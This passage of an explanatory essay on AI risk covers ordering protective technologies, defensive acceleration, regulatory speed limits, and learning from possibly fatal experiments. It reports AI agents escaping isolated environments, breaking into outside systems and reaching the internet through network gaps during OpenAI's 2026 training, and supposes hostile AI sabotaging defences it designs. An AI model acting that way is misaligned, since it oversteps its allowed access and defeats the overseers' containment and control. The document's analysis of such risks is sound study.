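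*Differential technological development* (2015), a GiveWell blog post by Nick Beckstead, estimates how much added AI risk would cancel the benefit of developing AI a year sooner. Beckstead used a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. He spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015, or about 0.16 points a year, and assumed that safely developed AI would make the remaining risk negligible. On these assumptions, developing AI a year sooner makes extinction less likely unless it raises the AI risk by more than 0.16 points, a relative increase of about 3.3%.

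His model doesn't estimate how much haste would raise the AI risk. As an illustration, he supposes that 20 more years of research would halve it, from 5% to 2.5%. Developing AI a year sooner would then add 0.125 percentage points of AI risk and remove 0.16 points of other risk, so developing it faster would be slightly safer.

McAleese uses quite different figures. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk, and that each year of safety research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. He estimates that natural disasters, nuclear war and climate change add only about 0.003 percentage points a year, so they give almost no reason to hurry. Engineered pandemics and other future technologies pose a bigger risk, which he puts at about 8% in total this century, compared with 10% for AI, using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates.

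McAleese thinks those totals are too close to give a clear answer, but his own figures favour waiting. Spread over a century, 8% is 0.08 points a year. Even if all of it fell within one decade, it would be 0.8 points a year, less than the one point he expects from a year of safety research. His numbers and Beckstead's lead to opposite conclusions mainly because McAleese's guess at how much a year of safety research achieves is eight times the guess in Beckstead's illustration.

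Beckstead also identifies a problem with assuming that the other risks are spread evenly over time. If AI is due in 2050 and advanced nanotechnology in 2060, bringing AI forward to 2045 does not reduce the risk from nanotechnology, because AI was going to arrive first anyway. Speeding up AI reduces the risk from another technology only if it lets AI arrive before a technology that would otherwise have come first.

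AI may also make the other dangers arrive sooner. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) warned that AI could speed up biotechnology and help people with little expertise to engineer pathogens. AI might then be able to help someone make a pathogen before it could stop the resulting pandemic. In that case, R in the example above would raise the background hazard before removing it, and the case for putting R first would be much weaker.

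McAleese prefers to change the order by having governments slow down synthetic biology and nanotechnology, rather than by speeding up AI. AI could then arrive first without arriving any sooner, and safety researchers would have just as much time to work. He admits this would take a great deal of coordination.

### Which AI capabilities should come first?

People can also choose which AI applications to develop first, since a system that forecasts wars and one that designs viruses don't have to arrive together. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends accelerating several kinds of application. Forecasting tools would help decision makers see dangers coming. Automated negotiators and treaty inspectors could help rivals agree to slow down and check that everyone complied. Other tools would address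 particular threats by securing computer systems, detecting new viruses or automating AI safety research.

Forethought suggests collecting specialized training data, writing tests that developers can aim to pass, and persuading laboratories to set aside computing power. Some of the work has little to do with AI itself. For example, a forecasting system is useless to a government that doesn't trust it, so its makers could start building that trust before the system is ready.

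For applications with obvious commercial value, Forethought expects that outside effort might speed up their arrival by only a few weeks or months. It argues that even this could be crucial if a protective capability then arrives before the danger it addresses. The argument is most convincing for step risks, where a defence that arrives a day late may be useless. For a state risk like the one in the table, the benefit is more gradual. Each month sooner that P arrives lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.008, whether or not P arrives before R.

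Some of these tools could also do harm. Forethought warns that better coordination could help a small group seize and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could make threats more credible.

William MacAskill, writing for Forethought in January 2026, proposes writing a preferred order of development into an international agreement. Only a joint international project could carry out very large training runs meant to produce AI that can automate AI research, design chips or create other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes. Governments would meanwhile encourage what he calls "artificial wisdom", such as AI for forecasting, policy advice and ethical deliberation.

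MacAskill considers automated AI research the most worrying capability because it would speed up all the others and leave people little time to respond. He thinks the rule is enforceable because only a handful of companies can afford the training runs, and they could still make large profits from permitted systems. But he acknowledges that a third party might adapt a permitted model for a prohibited use. One reader raised the difficult question of where he would draw the line around AI that can do AI research.

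It is especially difficult because automated safety research is on Forethought's own list of capabilities to accelerate. Safety researchers write code, train models and interpret experiments, as capability researchers do, so a system that can do safety research can probably do much of capability research too. MacAskill's order has also become harder to achieve, because governments would now have to take this capability away from companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, that use it every day.

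### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration, the idea of speeding up technologies that make attacks fail. He prefers defences that protect everyone directly ("armor the sheep") to ones that track down attackers ("hunt down all the wolves"). Hunting attackers tends to require a powerful central authority, and a hostile AI could turn that authority's surveillance systems against people.

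Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) replies to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with engineered pathogens in 2030. Buterin thinks existing ideas could make such an attack much less reliable, and an AI that couldn't be sure of success might not attack at all. He guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and stronger immune defences in the airways by 1.5. If these effects multiply, transmission falls by a factor of 18. A patient who would have infected 15 people would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out.

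He also wants to slow superintelligence down. Windows Central reports that he has proposed a "soft pause button" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time. This would be a protective technology too, and somebody would have to build it before then.

In cybersecurity, the order that matters may be who gets a tool first. Buterin expects that if only attackers have a superintelligent bug finder, they will find many flaws to exploit. If software developers have it too, they can find and fix the flaws before they release their code. This is the basic argument for giving defenders early access to AI models with strong hacking skills. The people who maintain operating systems and hospital networks could use a new model for weeks or months before the public gets it.

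Defenders need a head start long enough to finish their repairs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between major advances in AI with the time people need to assess an advance and respond to it. If a stronger bug finder appears every three months and hospitals need six months to install the fixes, they will still be repairing the flaws one model found when the next arrives. They won't necessarily fall further behind, because the advances may be small or existing safeguards may already cover them. Early access also helps less if some of the defenders are government agencies that keep flaws secret for their own attacks.

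In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack but doubts it would happen in time. In the comments, Yudkowsky asks why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage. He argues that if defences naturally kept pace with dangers, such an AI should have existed beforehand.

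Another participant, Abram Demski, points out that the most capable AI systems in the scenario are all hostile and would be designing the defences, so they could do the job badly. Tom Davidson suggests a check: developers could ask the AI and human experts each to list the 50 most promising defensive projects, and treat a glaring omission from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo doubts that this would settle anything, since the experts would disagree among themselves and the AI could point to all the other defensive work it was doing. Relying on AI to design defences is also a problem for changing the order, because a defence that only a superintelligence can design cannot arrive before superintelligence.

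*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives another reason for pessimism, which is that if advanced AI spreads to terrorists, defences have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. Even if there were a 90% chance of an adequate defence against each of six kinds, the chance of an adequate defence against all six would be only 53%. The paper accepts that defensive technology could prevent some catastrophes. This applies best to accidents, since a vaccine against one escaped virus is useful whatever other viruses exist, whereas a determined attacker can look for a weapon that nobody has prepared for.

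### Can anyone tell which technologies protect?

Nielsen supports the aim of differential technological development but doubts that the category of protective technologies is clear enough to guide funding. During the Cold War, many analysts thought that an American missile shield, though it sounds defensive, would make a nuclear first strike more tempting because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Climate-altering technology could limit global warming, but Bostrom uses a version of it as an example of what not to develop, because it might let one person change the climate for everyone. Nielsen finds that well-informed people often disagree about whether a technology is protective, even when they each consider the answer obvious.

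History isn't encouraging either. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

Sandberg takes this as evidence that foresight is unreliable but not hopeless. Prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature. Physicists could tell in advance that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies, including AI. Nielsen suggests that independent groups should regularly re-examine whether a project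 still looks protective.

### When protection and danger share the same research

Sometimes one experiment produces both useful and dangerous knowledge. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive for mice, for pest control, and accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They published their results, although similar changes might make human smallpox deadlier.

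Clancy argues that shared research may still favour protection because new technology is usually expensive at first and gets cheaper as people refine it, so large groups can use a discovery before small ones can. At its peak, the American atomic bomb project used about one in a thousand of the country's workers. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 also needed a lot of money and coordination, and Clancy thinks societies could use other new science in the same way. His argument works if the main threat is a small group of terrorists, but it is much less reassuring if the threat is a government or an AI system with a government's resources.

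Safety research on AI raises a similar problem, because a technique that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful. Buterin generally supports this research, except where it turns into improving capabilities. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that the effect on the pace of AI development varies a lot between projects. A better negotiation tool would hardly change it, whereas automated research in one field could spill over into others. In such cases, Forethought recommends weighing the benefit of having the tool sooner against the preparation people would lose if advanced AI also came sooner.

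Suppose a safety project lowers the risk of launching a superintelligence from 20% to 18% but also brings the launch forward by two months. If other safety research lowers the risk by half a percentage point a month, losing two months of it adds back one point, and the project is still worth doing. If other research lowers the risk by more than one point a month, the project does more harm than good.

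### Making protection pay

Even clearly protective technologies need funding. Bostrom notes that markets may provide too little protection against existential risks, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. Nielsen therefore thinks the central task is to change the incentives of a liberal society, including its markets, so that it strongly favours protective technology while keeping its liberal values. He thinks making one AI system safe is not enough, because a rival can build an unsafe one. But he would not give protection absolute priority, because he fears this would lead to a culture so cautious that it harmed itself in the long run.

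MacAskill writes that governments can offer grants and prizes, build the technology themselves, or use an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product before anyone has made it. Solar power shows how well early support can work. According to Sandberg, the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total sales, or almost 90% over ten doublings. But people buy solar panels because they want electricity every day. A system for detecting new pathogens may have no private customers until a pandemic starts, so a government would probably have to keep paying for it.

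Most recent proposals focus on speeding up protective technologies because this requires much less agreement than holding back dangerous ones. One willing funder can start a vaccine programme, whereas a ban fails if a single capable group ignores it. Sandberg finds that bans work best when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide. Training the most advanced AI systems requires huge data centres, but many people want the results and no single authority is in charge.

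Speeding up protection can help even if the dangerous technology comes first. In the 60-month example, if R is already here and P is 24 months away, the chance of ruin is 27%. Getting P in 12 months lowers it to 19%.

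## The case for small steps under a speed limit

Putting protective technologies first works only if people can tell in advance which technologies are dangerous, and often they can't. Supporters of the fifth position would therefore let a risky technology grow a little at a time, watch what it does, and allow the next step only if the results are reassuring. They hope to discover any danger while it is still small enough to survive.

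### The value of keeping a choice open

Two economics papers from 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, explained why irreversible decisions call for extra caution. Both considered choices where only one option can be undone. For example, a government can leave a valley wild and still dam it next year, but it can't restore the wild valley after damming it. If people will know more next year, leaving the valley alone has an extra benefit, called *option value*, that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

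Suppose a technology will turn out to be worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If people wait one period and learn its value, they will adopt it only if that value is positive. With a discount factor of 0.9 for the delay, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 5.2 more than adopting now, even though adopting now has a positive expected value.

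In this example, waiting is the better choice if it has more than about a 4% chance of revealing the truth. Irreversibility matters much more than that chance. If people could withdraw a bad technology after losing only 3, adopting it immediately would be worth 7.4, and they would have no reason to wait.

But the passage of time may teach people nothing about a technology that nobody uses. They can then try it on a small scale. Suppose they adopt a tenth of it now, at a tenth of the gain or loss, and this reveals which kind it is. If it is good, they adopt the rest a period later. This plan is worth 6.7:

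| | Time alone reveals the answer | Only use reveals the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everything now | 2 | 2 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Try a tenth now, then decide | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The small trial is never much worse than the best alternative, which is a good reason to prefer it when people don't know how they will learn. The ideal trial is the smallest one that gives a clear answer, because a bad technology does lasting harm even at a tenth of full scale.

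Economists who study AI regulation have reached different conclusions partly because they assume different columns of this table. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), assume that society learns about the risks as time passes, whatever firms do. They find that adoption should be gradual, usually slow at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), assumes that regulators learn about harms from real use. Delay therefore postpones the discovery of harms, so he generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it, which would be hard with a technology that could end civilization.

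### A speed limit for an over-eager firm

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model and adds a firm whose interests differ from society's. The technology has a level, which might represent how widely people use an AI system or how far its developer has scaled it up. The level can rise or stay the same, but it can't fall. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at first nobody knows which. A higher level increases both the gains if the technology is beneficial and the losses if it is harmful.

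The firm chooses the level in each period. It either captures more than its share of the gains or suffers less than its share of the harm. A firm that would receive the full gain of 10 but bear only 10 of the loss of 30 breaks even when it is 50% sure that the technology is beneficial, while society, which bears the whole loss, breaks even at 75%. If everyone is 60% sure, the firm wants to go ahead, but society should not let it.

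Both the firm and the regulator learn more as the level rises and as time passes. The firm always knows at least as much as the regulator, who can't tell how much more it knows. The regulator can tax the technology, subsidize it, cap it, or combine these.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps the level in each period and imposes no tax below the cap. To find the cap, the regulator works out how she would develop the technology if she controlled it herself and had only her own information. In the example above, she would set the cap at a tenth for the first period. She would then remove it if the trial went well, or keep it at a tenth permanently if the trial went badly.

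They prove two theorems about this rule. One is that it gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however far its interests diverge from society's in the ways the model allows. No rule can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by steering the technology herself, because the firm might know nothing that she doesn't. The speed limit always does at least that well on average. If the firm goes up to the cap, it does what she would have done. If it stays below the cap, it must have a private reason for caution, and a reason strong enough to hold back the firm would also justify caution for society, which has more to fear.

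The other theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to her own rule. A regulator who announces one policy may later prefer another, and a firm that expects this can change its behaviour to influence her. She may also rule out some possibilities as she learns, or lose her reasons for enforcing a rule once the technology has advanced. If the technology comes in a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of the rules with the best worst-case guarantee that she would never have reason to replace. The others use the same cap, but some reward the firm for getting closer to it. The regulator would later want to cancel those rewards, because society benefits if the firm stops early without them.

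The results still hold if waiting makes the technology safer, for example because safety research or new laws catch up with it. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume safety improves more slowly at higher levels, where harms are harder to repair. Slow scaling then gives people time to fix problems as well as find them.

This is a strong case for one form of regulation over others, but it does not show that the outcome will be safe, because even the best possible guarantee can be poor if the regulator learns little. The model also has only one firm and one regulator, so it leaves out what a firm could gain by moving to a country with a higher limit.

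### Why a cap works better than a tax

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) presents an earlier model that covers only learning by doing. In that model, the best rule is a fixed fee plus a hard quota. The firm pays the fee to take part and can then develop the technology up to the quota without further tax. Since the fee is the same however far the firm goes, it doesn't distort the decision to stop when bad news arrives.

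They compare this to a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test new products under relaxed rules within set limits. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted some form of sandbox for financial technology, and the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI.

A tax on each step, the standard economic remedy for pollution, can fail badly. Suppose each further step is worth 1 if the technology is safe, the firm bears a tenth of any harm, and the tax is 0.5 a step. As steps pass without a disaster, the firm becomes almost certain that the technology is safe, but the possible disaster keeps growing. The tax leaves the firm a gain of about 0.5 from each step, so it continues until its own expected loss from another step reaches that amount. By then, society's expected loss from another step is 5, and the most it could gain is 1.

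If the news is always just good enough to keep the firm going, society's losses have no limit. A tax of 0.9 would prevent this, but a firm that began only 80% sure of the technology might then never start. A quota stops the firm no matter how confident it has become. Koh and Sanguanmoo think such unjustified optimism is natural when the harm would come all at once, as in an engineered pandemic, because every year without one looks like evidence of safety.

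They also consider a regulator who learns as the technology develops. She should move the quota, but only when her own beliefs change. A regulator without expertise who relies on the firm's assurances can't safely raise it. This gives governments a practical reason to employ people who can test AI systems themselves.

### Small steps and leaps

This leaves open how large a step should be. *Social Experimentation with Interdependent and Expanding Technologies* (Garfagnini and Strulovici, 2015) offers a way to measure the size of a step. In its model, all possible technologies lie along a line, and people know the payoffs of those they have tried. Payoffs follow a continuous random path along the line, so an untried technology is likely to have a payoff close to those of its neighbours. An incremental experiment tries a technology between two known ones, while a radical experiment tries one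 beyond the furthest yet tried.

A radical experiment is much less predictable. Halfway between two known technologies a distance d apart, the variance of the payoff is σ²d/4, where σ measures how quickly payoffs vary along the line. At a distance d beyond the frontier, the variance is σ²d, four times as large, and it grows without limit as the leap gets longer. A leap also makes everything between the old frontier and the new one easy for others to try, so it affects much more than the technology the experimenter had in mind.

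Their model has no catastrophes, but one is easy to add. Suppose the payoff at the frontier is 0, σ is 1, and any technology with a payoff below −3 is fatal to whoever tries it. A single leap of four units then carries a 6.7% chance of ruin. If people advance one unit at a time and stop for good as soon as a payoff falls below −1, the chance of ruin is less than 1%. Small steps help because a very bad technology usually has fairly bad neighbours, which people come across first.

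Firms in the model have no such safety rule and tend to alternate between small experiments and leaps. Small experiments gradually use up what there is to learn between known technologies, which makes a leap more attractive, and the leap then gives small experiments more to explore. A highly successful leap encourages another straight away. Eventually a leap disappoints so badly that nobody will pay to go further, and research beyond the frontier ends. But firms stop because of poor returns, and a dangerous technology may be very profitable until it does harm.

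### Thresholds and pauses at OpenAI

AI laboratories already use a version of the stepwise approach. They define capability thresholds and promise not to pass one until they have suitable safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. The company will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must also cover its development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

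In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company promised to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. A separate incident had added to the pressure in July, when OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

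OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed development by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it trained and tested smaller models, much as the theory of small trials recommends. OpenAI estimated that monitoring, only one of its safeguards, added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

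On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards for its release, so the threshold served as a checkpoint before deployment and did not limit the model's capability.

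A broader pause followed later that month. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case, the evidence-based argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system against further attacks.

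The pause ended on 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The checks that ended the pause may therefore have missed some problems.

In November OpenAI set out its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes them in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model now passes through three stages: research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to the public. Before each move, a safety review has to approve both the model and its safeguards. Research models train without internet access behind three layers of isolation, and OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out so that engineers can find weak points. A central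 system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

That is much faster than in September, when OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and the stop button was probably not the main cause of September's delay. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring caught the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began looking at it three minutes later. In August, OpenAI had said its teams should pause an activity if they could not dismiss the most serious kind of alert within 30 minutes. If this was such an alert, they missed the target by about two hours.

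A larger gap between these rules and the theory is that OpenAI sets its own thresholds. In the models, a regulator sets the cap for society's benefit because the firm is too eager. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders. If the leaders are willing to proceed at 50% confidence when society would require 75%, their thresholds will reflect the 50%.

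### When small steps fail

Small steps help only if a harmful technology gives a warning while it is small and people then stop. Let x be the probability that both happen. In the example with a trial of one-tenth, the value of the plan is about 1.8 + 4.9x:

| Chance of a warning that people heed | Value of the plan | Chance of the full loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7 | 0% |
| 50% | 4.3 | 10% |
| 25% | 3.0 | 15% |
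| 0% | 1.8 | 20% |

If we compare only average outcomes, the trial beats immediate adoption even if x is only 4%. Someone who wants to keep the chance of the full loss below 5%, as an insurer might, needs x to be above 75%. If warnings appear 80% of the time and people heed 80% of them, x is 64%, which is below that threshold.

Warnings may never appear if the danger arrives suddenly between one step and the next. The random path in Garfagnini and Strulovici's model has no jumps, so a short step seldom brings a large surprise, but AI capabilities may jump. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it says these documents probably can't match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power soon, because new complexity emerges at each level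 of capability.

The July break-in illustrates the problem. As 日本時事新聞 recounts, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an internal software service as a message board and to reach the internet. OpenAI began treating this as a security incident only on 5 July, a day after the service had become unstable and stopped working. The company later called the episode a "warning shot", which is accurate because the damage was limited and repairable. With a somewhat more capable system, the first warning might have been damage that nobody could repair. Smaller steps can't help if the smallest dangerous step is already fatal, which is clear even without the formal results on how much anyone can learn from experiments that might kill the experimenter.

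Delayed harm is a different problem. Suppose a company doubles the scale of a system every three months and the harm takes a year to appear. By then, the system is 16 times as large as the one that caused the harm. To stay within one doubling, the company has to leave more than a year between steps. A speed limit protects against this if the regulator knows roughly how long the delay is, but a threshold that the company can cross as soon as it passes its tests does not. A ceiling on the risk taken each month would have the same problem as the threshold, because nobody can count a risk that isn't yet visible.

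Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for an even harder case, in which a side effect becomes visible only after a technology has been at a high level for a long time. Both a long small-scale trial and a short large-scale trial would miss it, so people could find the harm only by exposing themselves to a lot of it.

Finally, small steps can fail because the developer never stops. Since technology can't move backward in these models, nearly all the benefit of small steps comes from willingness to stop after bad news. OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days show that a leading laboratory will delay its work to repair its safeguards. In both cases the repairs allowed work to resume, so the pauses are weak evidence of what the company would do if it could not make an AI model safe. Because each step is small, it is also easy to argue that one more will hardly matter.

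OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call for them in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that laboratories would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman don't say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

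The commentator Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is unfair to the idea of a moving limit, which Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. But their cap has a definite value in every period, and the firm doesn't choose it.

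## Can a civilization learn which discoveries are fatal without making them?

Advancing in small steps depends on learning from the early ones, and most learning happens by trial and error. When an error can destroy the experimenter, trial and error may teach very little, and researchers have worked out how little in several precisely defined settings.

### Learning by trial and error

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to spend some coins finding out which machine pays best, and wants to spend the rest on that machine. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) uses the example of doctors who have two medicines and a long line of patients, and can learn how well each medicine works only by giving it to people.

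Statisticians judge a strategy by its *regret*, which is how much less reward it earns than always choosing the best option. Suppose one medicine cures 60% of patients and another cures 50%. Doctors who give the worse one to 50 patients before settling on the better one have a regret of five cures on average. The best strategies have a regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients, so going from 1,000 patients to 10,000 adds about as much regret as going from 100 to 1,000. Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than the number of choices, so that the average loss per choice shrinks to zero.

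These strategies try every option repeatedly, which is fine as long as an early mistake doesn't prevent later successes.

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim recasts Bostrom's urn of inventions as a multi-armed bandit problem. Drawing from an urn is pure luck, but a bandit player uses earlier results to choose where to look next. Manheim then replaces the slot machines with an unfamiliar landscape, where a robot representing civilization searches for rewards, which represent new technologies, and may fall into a trap it can't escape. The robot will miss the best rewards if it is too timid and eventually fall into a trap if it is too bold. In this model, differential technological development means fencing off the ground most likely to hold traps.

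People need to know roughly where the dangers are before they can restrict research to avoid them. Manheim adds that further research can make what used to be safe dangerous, so a long record of safe trials can go out of date. This can happen when technologies depend on one another, as when modern farms need satellites, computer chips and remote servers. By his formula, a system that needs ten components, each with a 1% chance of failure, fails 9.6% of the time, and one that needs a hundred fails 63% of the time.

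### When the only bad news is fatal

*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies how people learn about a new technology from its failures. In its example, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after a series of incidents on Boeing's 787 in which lithium-ion batteries may have caused fires. In the simplest version of the model, a sound technology never fails and a faulty one fails at random, so a single failure proves the fault and everyone returns to the old technology. As long as nothing fails, people grow steadily more confident in the new one.

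Suppose the old equipment costs 1 a year. The new equipment costs nothing if it is sound, but if it is faulty it fails once every two years on average, at a cost of 4 each time. Someone who had to choose once and for all should pick the new equipment only if the chance of a fault is below 50%. Someone who can switch back after the first failure, and who discounts the future at 5% a year, should try it even if that chance is as high as 92%. For a single user, Keller and Rady's cutoff is

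p* = (r + λ)s / ((rh + s)λ),

where r is the discount rate, λ is the failure rate of faulty equipment, h is the cost of a failure and s is the yearly cost of the old equipment.

If the failure is instead fatal, the user loses everything they have, worth 100 a year, from then on and can no longer switch back. The cutoff becomes (r + λ)s/(100λ), or 1.1%.

The trial is also no longer useful as a trial, because the user has less reason to stop the longer nothing fails, and the only news that would justify stopping arrives too late. Anyone who starts and then follows the evidence has therefore accepted the whole risk, although it may feel like an experiment they can end at any time. Keller and Rady's users can at least learn from each other's failures, as one aircraft maker learned from another's, but humanity has no other civilization to learn from.

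Separate experiments work in much the same way. Imagine a line of research with a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case each experiment carries a 5% risk of ruin. Otherwise it is harmless. A dangerous line would produce 20 safe experiments in a row with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. By Bayes' rule, survivors should then put the probability of danger at

(0.2 × 0.36) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.36) = 8%.

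But the chance of having died on the way was 0.2 × 0.64, or 13%.

| Experiments | Survivors' estimate that the research is dangerous | Chance of ruin by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 13% |
| 50 | 2% | 18% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 20% |

The survivors become almost certain that the research is safe because, if it had been dangerous, they would almost certainly be dead. If the failures were survivable, the first 20 experiments would have the same 13% chance of causing one, but people would learn of the danger from it and could stop.

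The survivors are right to feel safer, because their next experiment carries a 0.4% risk, compared with 1% for the first. But this lower risk doesn't justify the decision to begin, because anyone who planned to run 100 experiments was accepting a 20% chance of ruin.

### What a clean record can show

People without a prior estimate can still calculate which hazards a record of safe trials rules out. If each trial has a probability q of ruin, the chance of n safe trials in a row is (1 − q)^n. This falls below 5% when q is above roughly 3/n, so n safe trials exclude only hazards above that level with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Twenty safe experiments exclude hazards above about 15%, but excluding the 5% hazard in the example would take 59.

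Repeated trials are a terrible way to learn about a fatal hazard. Excluding one with 95% confidence takes so many trials that, if the hazard were real, the people running them would have a 95% chance of dying. Higher confidence requires more trials, which would raise that chance further.

Many important experiments also provide only one trial before people must judge their safety, and a single safe trial rules out, with 95% confidence, only hazards above 95%. On its own, the safe outcome of the first nuclear test would have been compatible with a 50% chance of igniting the atmosphere. Calculations gave physicists much better grounds for confidence.

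Some philosophers doubt that people can learn even this much from their own survival. Anyone who looks back will find that their civilization survived, however great the hazard was, so survival may seem to be no evidence of how great it was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting blind spot an "anthropic shadow" in 2010. If survival is no such evidence, survivors in the example should still put the probability of danger at 20% after 20 safe experiments, not 8%.

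The usual reply is a story by the philosopher John Leslie in which all 50 marksmen in a firing squad miss the prisoner. The prisoner could only have observed survival, but would be foolish not to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

The disagreement between the two sides is easier to see with many civilizations. Say 1,000 of them run the same 20 experiments, and any danger comes from a law of physics, so it is the same for all of them. All 1,000 survive if the research is harmless, and about 358 survive if it is dangerous. Someone who reasons as a random pick from whichever survivors exist learns nothing from surviving, because every survivor has a clean record either way. Someone who thinks they are more likely to exist in a world with more survivors lowers their probability that the research is dangerous to 8%.

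Philosophers haven't settled which way of reasoning is correct, but 8% seems the better guide for a civilization deciding what to do next. If its scientists wrote instructions before the first experiment for their successors to open after 20 safe ones, they would compare an 80% chance that the research was harmless with a 7% chance that it was dangerous and everyone had been lucky. The 7% is about 8% of the combined 87%.

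Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's survival avoids the dispute. The Moon's craters record large impacts whether or not people on Earth could have survived similar ones, but new technologies leave no such record elsewhere.

### Why thorough explorers come to grief

*Open Problem: Risk of Ruin in Multiarmed Bandits* (Perotto et al., 2019) proposed adding bankruptcy to the bandit problem. In this *survival bandit*, the player starts with a budget that rises with each gain and falls with each loss, and has to stop if it runs out. Even the definition of regret was unclear, because the player wants both high rewards and a low chance of ruin, and these goals can conflict.

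Riou and colleagues define regret by counting only the rewards a player collects before going broke. They prove that no strategy achieves sublinear regret in every case. The result applies when the starting budget is small compared with the number of rounds and at least one machine offers some chance of surviving indefinitely.

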